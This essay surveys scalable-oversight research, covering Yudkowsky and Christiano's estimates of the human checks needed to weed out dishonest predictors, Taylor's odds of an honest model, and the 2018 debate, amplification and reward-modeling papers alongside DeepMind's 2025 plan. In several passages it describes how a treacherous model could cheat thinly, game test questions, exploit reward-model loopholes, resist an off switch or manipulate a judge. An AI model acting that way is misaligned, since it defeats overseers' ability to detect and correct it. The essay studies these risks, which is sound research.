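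Each check takes a person a day, so 14 million checks would take 56,000 people a working year. Yudkowsky suspected that developers would need this many checks for every bad predictor they wanted to remove. Removing nearly a million bad predictors would then take about 14 trillion days of work, or almost five years for the entire world population working every day.

These people would also have to be trustworthy and intelligent, since the AI would be learning to imitate them. Yudkowsky called finding even 100 suitable people a "huge damned ask." He did not expect good governments to run a complicated alignment project involving millions of people. He also did not think developers could save time by letting an untrusted superintelligence choose its own questions. It might use the questions to manipulate the people answering, so it would have to learn from whatever examples the developers gave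 it.

The estimate depends heavily on what fraction of its messages a predictor must corrupt for an attack to succeed. About 14,000 checks would be enough if the attack required one corrupted message in a thousand, but developers would need 14 billion if it required only one in a billion. A system that is harder to subvert therefore needs less human data to audit.

### Fewer samples per predictor

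Christiano's best guess was that "under plausible assumptions" developers could manage with O(1) samples per bad predictor, meaning a number that does not grow with the size of the problem. He expected finding the method to be a tricky mathematical problem, but not frightening compared with the others he faced. If the number were ten, a million bad predictors would require ten million days of work, which is close to Yudkowsky's lower figure and about a millionth of his higher one.

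Choosing the checks well could greatly reduce the number of human judgments needed. Suppose an honest predictor is certain that a person will refuse a request, while a dishonest one gives a 50% chance that the person will agree. Each refusal halves the dishonest predictor's odds relative to the honest one's, so ten such checks reduce them by a factor of about 1,000. Yudkowsky's predictor avoids this by cheating only slightly on each question, so its answers never differ much from the honest predictor's.

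Christiano described an idea to Jessica Taylor that could deal with thin cheating. For each possible action, the system takes the lowest probability that any credible predictor gives it, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the honest predictor gives a fake message a probability of zero, the system does too, even if every other predictor gives it a high probability. A dishonest predictor therefore can't insert the message, and no human check is needed to stop it. This works only while the honest predictor remains among the credible ones.

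Yudkowsky had another objection to comparing predictors. Almost any exact message from a person is extremely improbable, so he saw no way to compare full predictions without giant tables of every possible message. After a few minutes' thought, he saw a possible solution for exact imitations, which was to train a second AI to tell real answers from predicted ones. He expected this to fail for imperfect imitations. Christiano thought this too was probably a solvable mathematical problem.

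The amount of human judgment a system needs depends heavily on whether it is allowed to make mistakes. In *Online Learning with an Almost Perfect Expert*, Brânzei and Peres (2018) studied a forecaster who hears predictions from *n* experts, one of whom is nearly always right. They proved that the best strategy makes only about log₄ *n* mistakes on average, or about ten for a million experts. But any of those ten could be a catastrophe. A system that must never be wrong has to ask a person whenever the remaining predictors disagree. If each of 999,999 bad predictors gives a wrong answer to a different question, the system may have to ask 999,999 times.

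Christiano believed that even if developers needed a million people, this would not rule out the plan. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about what those people would have to do, and Christiano considered this a technical disagreement, not a political one.

### Why Christiano gave up the ensemble

Christiano thought the number of samples per predictor was manageable, but he stopped relying on implicit ensembles. In *Prize for probable problems*, he wrote that a construction by Taylor and discussions with MIRI researchers had persuaded him that honesty needs a fairly large number of "extra bits", so even a good result from KWIK learning would be mediocre.

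A KWIK ("knows what it knows") learner answers only when it is confident and otherwise asks a person. If one of *K* predictors is correct and the learner may be off by at most ε, the number of questions it must ask grows roughly in proportion to *K*/ε². With an ε of 1%, that means something like 100,000 questions for ten predictors and ten billion for a million predictors, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

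The extra bits determine how large *K* must be. If it takes 20 more bits to specify an honest predictor than a dishonest one, only about one successful predictor in a million will be honest, and at 30 bits, about one in a billion. Christiano told Yudkowsky that the approach was probably stuck partly because a million predictors would not be enough.

In *How likely is a random AGI to be honest?*, Taylor estimated how common honest predictors are. A model that has predicted people well through several changes of subject may still give dishonest answers when it moves from training to use, because people then act on what it says. If it has its own goals, it could answer every unimportant question honestly and lie once the answers mattered. The naive view she started from, that ten models might be plenty, assumes that this move is no harder than another change of subject. In the worst case, all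 the successful models have their own goals, and developers need enough of them to include one whose goal happens to favour honest answers.

To estimate the odds, she considered how much of a mind's stock of concepts honesty takes up:

1. About 10% of human concepts are social.
2. About 5% of those concern cooperation.
3. Honesty makes up about 5% of the concepts that concern cooperation.

Together these guesses give honesty a share of one in 4,000. As a check, Taylor looked up how often the word "honest" occurs in English. She then supposed that an AI devotes 3% of its concepts to mirroring human ones, which makes honesty rarer still, though the AI might find some broader idea of honesty useful for its own purposes. She said she made up many of her numbers by intuition.

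Taylor's conclusion was more hopeful than Christiano's. She thought the shortage of honest models was not a fundamental obstacle if developers were willing to gather "millions of data points from humans". Both could be right, because a method can be possible and still cost too much to compete.

A commenter under her post, evidently Christiano, questioned whether honesty was the right concept to measure. He argued that even a malicious predictor has to work out the correct answer before it decides whether to lie. The honest predictor is in a sense one part of the malicious one, since it stops once it has the answer, so it might be simpler to specify in some kinds of network. He called for researchers to formalise this argument. If it held, far fewer predictors would be needed.

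Taylor also doubted that one honest predictor would be enough. KWIK learning theory assumes that the correct predictor makes the best possible use of its evidence, which no real system can do. A dishonest predictor could concentrate its computing power on the questions developers use for testing, outperform the honest one on those questions, and get it eliminated.

Combining answers creates a further problem. Suppose a person will answer 0 to one question and 1 to another, but the AI cannot tell which will get which. Predicting 50% for each answer is reasonable for either question alone. The person's two answers always add up to 1, but if the AI samples its two predictions separately, they add up to 0 a quarter of the time and to 2 another quarter. Checking one question at a time cannot reveal this error. Amplification combines enormous numbers of answers, so a dishonest predictor has many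 places to hide such errors. Taylor gave up on using untrusted predictors to predict large combinations exactly. She still thought that a team of approximate copies could be useful, like clones with slightly different personalities, and Christiano agreed.

In a later discussion of a similar imitation method, one participant argued that the number of human checks would grow at most in proportion to the ratio of treacherous models to correct ones, and did not consider this fatal. This is reassuring if the ratio is 100 to 1, but the ratio doubles with every extra bit of information needed for honesty.

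### Inputs that nobody has tested

Low-bandwidth oversight is meant to keep each agent's inputs small enough to test. An agent whose entire input fits into *b* bits can receive at most 2ᵇ different inputs. The table shows how long one person would need to answer all of them, assuming 200,000 quick answers or 250 day-long answers a year.

| Limit on what an agent sees | Possible inputs | 30 seconds per answer | One day per answer |
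|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | About one working day | 4 years |
| 20 bits | 1 million | 5 years | 4,200 years |
| 30 bits | 1.1 billion | 5,400 years | 4.3 million years |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 5.5 million years | 4.4 billion years |

Thirty bits can encode about three words from a vocabulary of a thousand. Christiano's proposed test of 100 million questions could cover every input of up to 26 bits, which is less than three such words. The limit must also apply to everything an agent sees rather than to each message separately, since three ten-bit messages allow as many combinations as one 30-bit message.

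A complete table of human answers would replace the imitator and so remove the problem of dishonest predictors in that part of the system. But for inputs above about 30 bits, or roughly three words, developers have to rely on the AI to treat untested inputs much like the tested ones, and a person who thinks for a day normally reads far more than that.

### How often training consulted the expert in 2018

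Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei published the first counts from a working version of amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (October 2018). They trained an AI on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A hard-coded program, rather than a human, played H and divided the questions.

| Task | Queries to the program playing H | Time for a person at 30 seconds each |
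|---|---|---|
| Evaluating expressions | 6,000 | 50 hours |
| Repeating a permutation | 7,000 | 58 hours |
| Searching with wildcards | 10,000 | 83 hours |
| Finding connected groups | 20,000 | 167 hours |
| Finding shortest paths | 24,000 | 200 hours |

Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers to learn the same tasks. Amplification needed far fewer queries because a second model, called H′, learned to imitate the program's decisions. H′ then took the program's place and produced the training data for the main AI.

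For example, one question is where an item ends up after 20 repetitions of the same shuffle. The program divides this into two questions, first where the item ends up after ten repetitions, and then where an item in that position ends up after ten more. H′ has to learn only this way of dividing the question, which is much easier than learning to answer it in one step. Christiano and colleagues expected the same to hold for realistic tasks, since dividing a task with an assistant's help is easier than solving it alone.

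This is good evidence against Rade's assumption that every round needs years of new expert work. H′ could reuse what it had learned as the main AI improved, although it needed regular updates because the AI's answers kept changing. But the program followed simple rules, and a person dividing a question about economic policy would be much harder to imitate. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples and perhaps a high-quality language model.

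The counts also concern only imitation. Neither model had been built to deceive its trainers, so the experiments did not measure how many checks it would take to catch a model that had. The researchers also chose the training questions so that every smaller question that might come up had a reasonable chance of being included. This would be harder in practice, because nobody would know all the smaller questions in an open-ended task in advance.

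### What human text and AI feedback changed

Language models have since greatly reduced the amount of human data that imitation needs, because H no longer has to teach them language or common sense. Developers then extend a limited number of human judgements with a reward model, which learns from people's ratings and scores outputs that nobody has read. They also use AI systems to write and rate training examples, so people may contribute only the instructions that those systems follow.

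The 2026 experiments on hidden traits show how little data can now change a model's behaviour. After filtering, Dang and colleagues had at most 245 records from each biased teacher, which was enough to pass on the habit of deleting things. If people could shape an AI's character as efficiently, one person writing a record a day could produce enough data in about a year.

Existing text is less useful for detection. People have written far more messages than Yudkowsky's fourteen million, but few of them record a full day of somebody's thinking. They would also be a poor test of honesty, as Taylor's argument shows, because a treacherous model has nothing to gain by mispredicting an old newspaper article. Developers still need new human judgements on questions where a lie would be useful to the model, and these are often the questions that people find hardest to answer.

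AI feedback cannot simply replace those judgements, because AI raters may share the same faults. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested small groups of reward models. They did better than single models, but the AI in training still found outputs that earned high scores without being good, because the models in each group made similar errors. The million-predictor scheme would fail in the same way, because if all the predictors make the same mistake, they never disagree and nobody asks a person.

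Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop deep learning, has revived the hope for an honest predictor. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he proposed a "Scientist AI" that learns to model what is true rather than what a person would say or rate highly. He argued that developers could keep almost all of their current data and methods, and that the new design need not cost more. One commenter read the proposal as another use of ensembles, in which many models each learn a plausible idea of what counts as a bad outcome, and the system rejects a plan if any of them predicts one. This would reduce the need for new human examples, but at least one model would still have to learn the right idea.

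Covering the possible inputs has become harder because modern systems read whole documents. A 1,000-word text drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words contains about 10,000 bits, so there are roughly 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of that length.

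## What the 2018 papers answered, deferred and left out

In 2018, three technical papers presented these forum ideas to machine-learning researchers. Christiano co-wrote two of them at OpenAI, on debate (May) and on amplification (October). The third, from DeepMind in November, proposed a related method called reward modeling. Christiano's prize contest had already closed, so most of the objections were public before any of the papers appeared.

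An objection counts here as *answered* if the authors give an argument or evidence that meets it, as *deferred* if they name the problem and leave it for later, and as *left out* if they do not raise it. It counts as *answered in part* if they meet only part of it.

### Three proposals

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two copies of an AI to argue before a human judge. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater, Alice, says Alaska while the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's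 mind. The judge hears only one line of argument, but each debater chose its statements knowing that the other would attack any weak point. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

The theory behind debate treats the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With perfect play, such a judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the very large class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if they take exponential time. For example, Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰ and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, so is at least one of the halves, and Bob picks it. After 100 such steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. This works only if Bob can always tell which half is wrong. Real debaters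 often cannot, which is why obfuscated arguments work.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on handwritten digits, with a program as the judge. It recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. They then let an honest debater and a liar, who could both see the whole picture, take turns choosing the pixels. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the pictures when the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and on 74.4% otherwise.

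Christiano and colleagues turned the amplification loop into a training method that runs continuously instead of in separate rounds. At first the AI answers at random, so H can answer only the easiest questions. The AI learns those answers and can then help H with slightly harder questions, whose answers it learns in turn. If all goes well, the AI ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H, although it answers in one step and does not keep the team's division of labour. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) announced the work as an AI safety technique "in its very early stages".

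Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed learning what a user wants separately from how to achieve it. A reward model learns from the user's feedback to predict how good an outcome is, and an agent learns by reinforcement to produce outcomes the model scores highly. The method assumes that an AI can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it. When the user cannot judge an outcome alone, agents trained in the same way on easier tasks help the user evaluate it. Leike and colleagues called this recursive reward modeling and considered it a form of iterated amplification. For example, someone training an AI to write a fantasy novel could use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and track how the characters develop.

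### What amplification assumed about decomposition

The October paper's key assumption is that a human can coordinate several copies of an AI to do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues illustrated it with a choice between two designs for a public transport system. The human asks some copies to compare the designs' usefulness, others to compare their costs, and others to look for risks. The question about cost divides again into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The human then weighs the answers, which involves value judgements that the AI is supposed to learn along the way.

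They thought that getting a team of copies to outperform a single copy should be easier than managing human staff. The copies can work one after another, so it doesn't matter if a task is hard to do in parallel. The team also doesn't have to be efficient, since ten copies that do only 10% better than one still provide something to learn from. They took the fact that human organisations often outperform individuals as support for assuming that a team of copies could outperform one.

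The assumption is modest for a single round, but the plan depends on improvement continuing over many rounds. If every round improves performance by 10%, 20 rounds multiply it by almost seven. If the first round gains 10% and each later round gains half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. This kind of limit fits Christiano's definition of an obstruction, and the comparison with organisations does not rule it out.

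In comparing the two methods, Irving and colleagues were more open about another premise, which is that ordinary amplification works only if a person can expose a lie by questioning it more easily than an AI can make the lie convincing. H therefore has to think of the question that would expose a bad answer.

The five algorithmic tasks could test very little of this, because H was replaced by a program that already had a good method for dividing each question. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The program also received immediate, correct answers to basic questions, such as whether a link connects two points in a network. In the shortest-path task, it checked the AI's suggestions against such facts and returned a question mark if they were inconsistent.

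The experiments show that a system can learn without an external reward, since nobody told the AI whether its final answers were right. But facts and consistency checks anchored the learning, much as the rules of Go anchored AlphaGo Zero. A person who breaks down a question about economic policy has much less to check the pieces against.

### The verdicts

None of the three papers fully answered any of the eight objections.

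| Objection | Debate | Amplification | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system of aligned parts may not be aligned | Deferred | Left out | Deferred |
| An imperfect copy may lose the original's alignment | Deferred | Left out | Deferred |
| Errors may build up over repeated rounds | Deferred | Answered in part | Deferred |
| Manipulative inputs may corrupt the human judge | Answered in part | Left out | Deferred |
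| Small tasks may not teach an AI to keep its user in control | Left out | Left out | Deferred |
| A safe method may miss insight or cost too much | Answered in part | Answered in part | Answered in part |
| People may not reason well enough to be amplified | Deferred | Left out | Deferred |
| Training may need too much human judgement | Answered in part | Answered in part | Deferred |

### Aligned parts and imperfect copies

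Christiano and colleagues asked whether a team of copies would be more capable than one copy. They did not directly address Yudkowsky's question of whether the team would still be trying to help. They came closest when they wrote that nobody would have to manage "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences", because training gives every copy the sole aim of solving its problem. But Yudkowsky's bureaucracy can go wrong even though its clerks have no conflicting preferences either.

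Debate relies on two opponents to expose each other's false claims, so it doesn't require a team of well-intentioned agents to be well-intentioned as a whole. A related problem remains for the judge, who may have to check an inference that contains unfamiliar words, or follow 100 statements while understanding only three at a time. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute about one lemma on page 1,729 of a proof, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. They asked whether a debater could hide a flaw that the opponent fails to point out, and left this to experiment.

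Leike and colleagues warned that when a user divides an evaluation in reward modeling, the parts must cover every aspect of the result. If nobody assesses some aspect, the agent being trained may push it in an arbitrary and harmful direction. This is another form of the problem Armstrong illustrated with a pigeon. They hoped that one agent could propose a division and another could point out what was missing, but they did not test this.

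On imperfect copies, Christiano and colleagues noted in the October paper that the trained AI might end up "solving the task in a totally different way" from H. They welcomed this because treating a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than dividing it. The same freedom raises Yudkowsky's X-and-only-X problem, which they did not discuss.

Debate does not train an AI to imitate anyone, but real training will still fall short of perfect play. Irving and colleagues hoped that slightly imperfect debaters would miss some arguments without deliberately misleading the judge, but called this hope "far from a solid argument". They also suggested letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which would make deliberate lies easy to detect, though perhaps still hard to refute. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a version of debate in which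 a debater can win by presenting evidence of dangerous thinking inside its opponent. If the tools for reading an AI's thoughts were good enough, this would be a form of informed oversight.

With reward modeling, an agent may pursue something other than what the reward model scores, and it may also find loopholes in the model. In an Atari example from Leike and colleagues, an agent trained against a reward model that no longer received feedback, and its predicted score kept rising while its real score collapsed. They thought such loopholes might be the greatest weakness of their approach.

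### Accumulating errors and manipulated judges

Leike and colleagues stated the objection about errors almost exactly as the critics had. They called it an important open question whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next, and accepted the argument by induction only if someone can bound the errors. They suggested using groups of agents and training agents to look for mistakes, but gave no evidence that either would be enough.

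The amplification experiments give some evidence that errors of knowledge need not grow out of control. On the task of repeating a shuffle, accuracy was slightly lower at each harder level, because a harder question needs several correct answers from the level below. If the AI answers the easiest questions correctly 99% of the time, and every level needs two correct answers from the one before, accuracy at the fifth level falls to 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%, even if the AI makes no new mistakes. In practice, training kept reducing the errors at the lower levels, and the AI learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. None of the tasks involved motives, so the experiments did not test the small errors of motive that worried Luca Rade.

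Debate avoids a long chain of overseers, but Irving and colleagues described how its training could go in circles. Both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because neither tells any. One of them then returns to lying and wins for a while. They knew of no theory that explains why self-play should converge. Their formal results assume that the judge never makes a mistake.

Irving and colleagues said more about manipulation. They thought it unlikely that one short sentence could turn a person against their own interests, so a limit on length would force an attacker to use several, and the opponent could win by pointing out the attempt. The persuasion experiments of 2026 give the limit some support, since an AI held to roughly human length and speed lost its lead over coached debaters. But Irving and colleagues accepted that the defence might fail against an AI that behaves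 well until its first successful attack frees it. An opponent's honesty may not be enough either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate can establish the right claim and still mislead the judge through strategic framing of true evidence.

The October paper has H look at only small parts of a long document, and gives the document's length as the reason, not the risk that it contains an attack. Christiano and colleagues mentioned manipulation as a fault of a rival method, training an AI to maximise users' satisfaction ratings. Leike and colleagues listed attacks on the reward model and interference with the user's feedback among their unsolved challenges. They also asked whether people could judge a debate between AIs that are more persuasive than humans.

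### User control and insight

Neither OpenAI paper discusses how an AI learns to keep its user informed and in control, although Christiano had listed the fragility of corrigibility among the obstacles that might make his plan fail. The transport example comes closest, because the AI should learn value judgements from how H weighs costs and benefits. The example doesn't address Dai's worry that people know things about helping others that they can't show in small pieces.

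Leike and colleagues considered a narrower version of the problem. They wrote that a correct reward function should remove certain incentives, including those to resist an off switch and to cheat when nobody is watching. They gave a short proof that if any course of events avoids all these problems, some reward function rewards only the courses of events that do. They acknowledged that an AI might still be unable to learn this function from a reasonable amount of data. They treated the question of when an agent should disobey its user as outside their scope.

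All three papers partly answered the objection about insight, because none of their methods requires a person to know how to find the solution. Leike and colleagues observed that a crucial idea may come from an analogy with another field, and that an AI imitating people's visible actions could miss it. With reward modeling, the agent finds its own method and the user judges only the result. In debate, an AI finds the decisive counterargument, even if no human could have thought of it. If a judge can compare any two of a million holiday destinations, debate can identify the best in two statements, whereas amplification needs about 20 levels of questions. Christiano and colleagues added that an advanced AI might take over finding useful smaller questions.

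This moves the difficulty from finding insights to recognising them. Irving and colleagues conceded that sophisticated reasoning may use methods people do not yet understand, and that a debater might not be able to convince a judge that these methods are sound.

Only the amplification paper measured its method's overhead. Training took modestly more steps than ordinary supervised learning and about twice as much computation per question. Christiano wanted the overhead to become negligible as AI systems grow, so an overhead that stayed that high would miss his target. But the factor of two depended on training about ten times on each answer, and the paper compared amplification with an AI that received correct answers, not with the free reinforcement learners Christiano wanted to match. Irving and colleagues gave reasons to hope that debate's overhead would be low, such as that looking for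 objections to one's own view is a good way to think, but accepted that methods needing no human input might still train faster. Leike and colleagues made low overhead a requirement but didn't estimate it.

### Human wisdom and human data

Irving and colleagues asked whether people believe what they want to hear. Psychologists use the term "belief bias" for the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. In theory, once judges are good enough, only the AI's capacity limits what debate can do, but Irving and colleagues did not know whether people are that good. They suggested, among other things, taking majority votes, training judges better, and keeping to questions that people judge well. They also called for experiments on moral questions about which the judges are biased. All this concerns how well someone judges one debate, which is a much easier test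 than Zhu's test of what that person would do with enormous power.

Leike and colleagues set aside the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine those of different people, "despite their obvious importance". They described their approach as agnostic about the user's values, so a user in one of Alex Zhu's epistemic pits could train an AI that faithfully serves the user's mistake. They thanked Zhu for detailed feedback but did not ask whether people reason well, so they arguably left that question out rather than deferring it. Christiano and colleagues accepted that human judgements of a transport system might be far from optimal, but did not consider people whose judgement stays poor after they get help. Dai's posts on human safety problems came out in December, too late for any of the papers to address.

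The 2018 papers gave more attention to the shortage of human data. In debate, a second model can learn to predict the judge's decisions, so most debates need no human judge. This model can be weaker than the debaters if judging is easier than debating. The model H′ served a similar purpose in amplification. Both ideas reduce the data needed for imitation, but not the number of checks needed to expose a model that occasionally deceives people.

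The first challenge Leike and colleagues listed was the amount of feedback. They thought an agent that had already learned about fairness and cooperation might need much less of it, which anticipated the effect of language models. They also estimated that paying people to describe the roughly 500,000 hours of feature films in one large database, as a source of data, would cost about $50 million, assuming ten hours of work per hour of film at $10 an hour. Their warning closest to Yudkowsky's concern was that people would have to review the failures that adversarial training uncovers, which might push the need for data "beyond affordable limits".

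### Why some objections disappeared

Christiano probably knew about the objections left out of the two papers he co-wrote, because he had paid people to send him objections only months earlier. The authors did not explain their choices, so what follows is inference.

One likely reason is the change of audience. The October paper's references include no forum thread and none of Christiano's own blog posts on amplification. Machine-learning researchers expect a method and measurements, and there was no agreed way to measure whether an AI was trying to help. The October paper partly answers the objections about error rates, amount of computing and number of examples, but leaves out those about motives, control and wisdom, which fits this explanation. The May paper contains far more discussion than experiment, which left space to cover human bias and manipulation.

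The claims had also become narrower. Christiano and colleagues offered a way to produce a training signal for tasks that people cannot judge directly, and did not argue that every AI in a long sequence would be aligned. Leike and colleagues wrote that their research direction was not a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. An objection to the full induction does not refute these smaller claims, but it still applies to the papers' motivation, because both present their methods as steps towards making much more capable AI safe.

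Christiano's view of what belongs to alignment may explain why the October paper does not discuss human wisdom. He excluded from alignment any problem that would also arise with a trustworthy human in the AI's place, such as a person's poor values. His view cannot explain why the paper also omits security and corrigibility, which he had made central to his own agenda. A better explanation for those omissions is that there was nothing to measure.

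### DeepMind's plan of April 2025

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI that matches highly skilled people at most non-physical tasks. The plan still relies on premises that the 2018 papers deferred, but no longer only on those. The paper's lead author, Rohin Shah, had discussed amplification with Christiano in forum comments.

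The relevant part of the plan, amplified oversight, aims for feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the AI's reasons for an output and could reflect without limit on the right decision. That is close to the considered judgement that HCH was meant to define. The method is also familiar, because any question too hard to supervise is "systematically reduced to ones that we hypothesize can be supervised". The old assumption about decomposition is therefore still an assumption, and is acknowledged as one. Amplification itself gets only a few sentences in the plan, and DeepMind chose to concentrate on debate.

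Debate's central claim is that refuting a lie is easier than avoiding getting caught in one. Shah and colleagues called this a key requirement and described whether it holds as a major focus of current work. Theory has advanced since 2018. In the original scheme, the honest side might need an exponential number of steps, and a liar could choose the random events in a simulation so that every step looked plausible but the outcome was extremely unlikely. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, found rules under which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even when the process is random. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. The later prover-estimator method, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to avoid this, works only for stable arguments.

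*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls the step from PSPACE to practical supervision tempting, but argues that research should instead begin with what an AI can learn.

Experiments with people and language models have given mixed results. In the studies that Shah and colleagues reviewed, two early tests with human debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on reading questions. A later test succeeded with skilled human debaters but failed when GPT-4 replaced them. Debates about code before judges who could not program gave mostly negative results, and training a model to debate raised accuracy by only about 4%. More recent work is somewhat more encouraging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports using debate for training, and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that judges' accuracy rose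 by an average of 12.9% when the AIs worked together to find the point they disagreed on.

The plan treats the human judge much as the 2018 papers did. Shah and colleagues expected people to be biased even on fairly simple questions, and proposed to model the biases and correct for them if they caused trouble. They also accepted that an AI may act for reasons nobody can put into words, which was the point of Dai's translator. They wrote that oversight should take such reasons into account but gave no method. Human data is also still scarce, and the plan assumes a fixed budget for supervision.

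The plan uses AI judges to save human effort, and one way to trust them is to have the previous, already aligned generation judge the next. This is Christiano's induction again, so every generation must be sound. AI judges must also benefit from debate as people do, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives reason to doubt. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%. The older Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although the fall could have been due to chance.

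The largest change since 2018 is in the plans for what to do if these premises fail. DeepMind uses amplified oversight only against faults in the training signal, and relies on separate methods for rare failures in unfamiliar situations. As a second line of defence, it plans to treat the AI as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring its actions. DeepMind assumes that progress will be fairly continuous, so its plan covers only the next few increases in capability, whereas Christiano had hoped for a solution that would scale indefinitely.

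Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, sets out what someone would have to show before relying on debate to stop an AI from sabotaging research inside an AI company. The AI must have become good at debating, success at debating must imply that it is mostly honest, it must not become much less honest once in use, and the work must tolerate some errors. The condition that success at debating implies honesty restates a hope that Irving and colleagues had called far from a solid argument. Buhl still lists open research problems that must be solved before the case is convincing.
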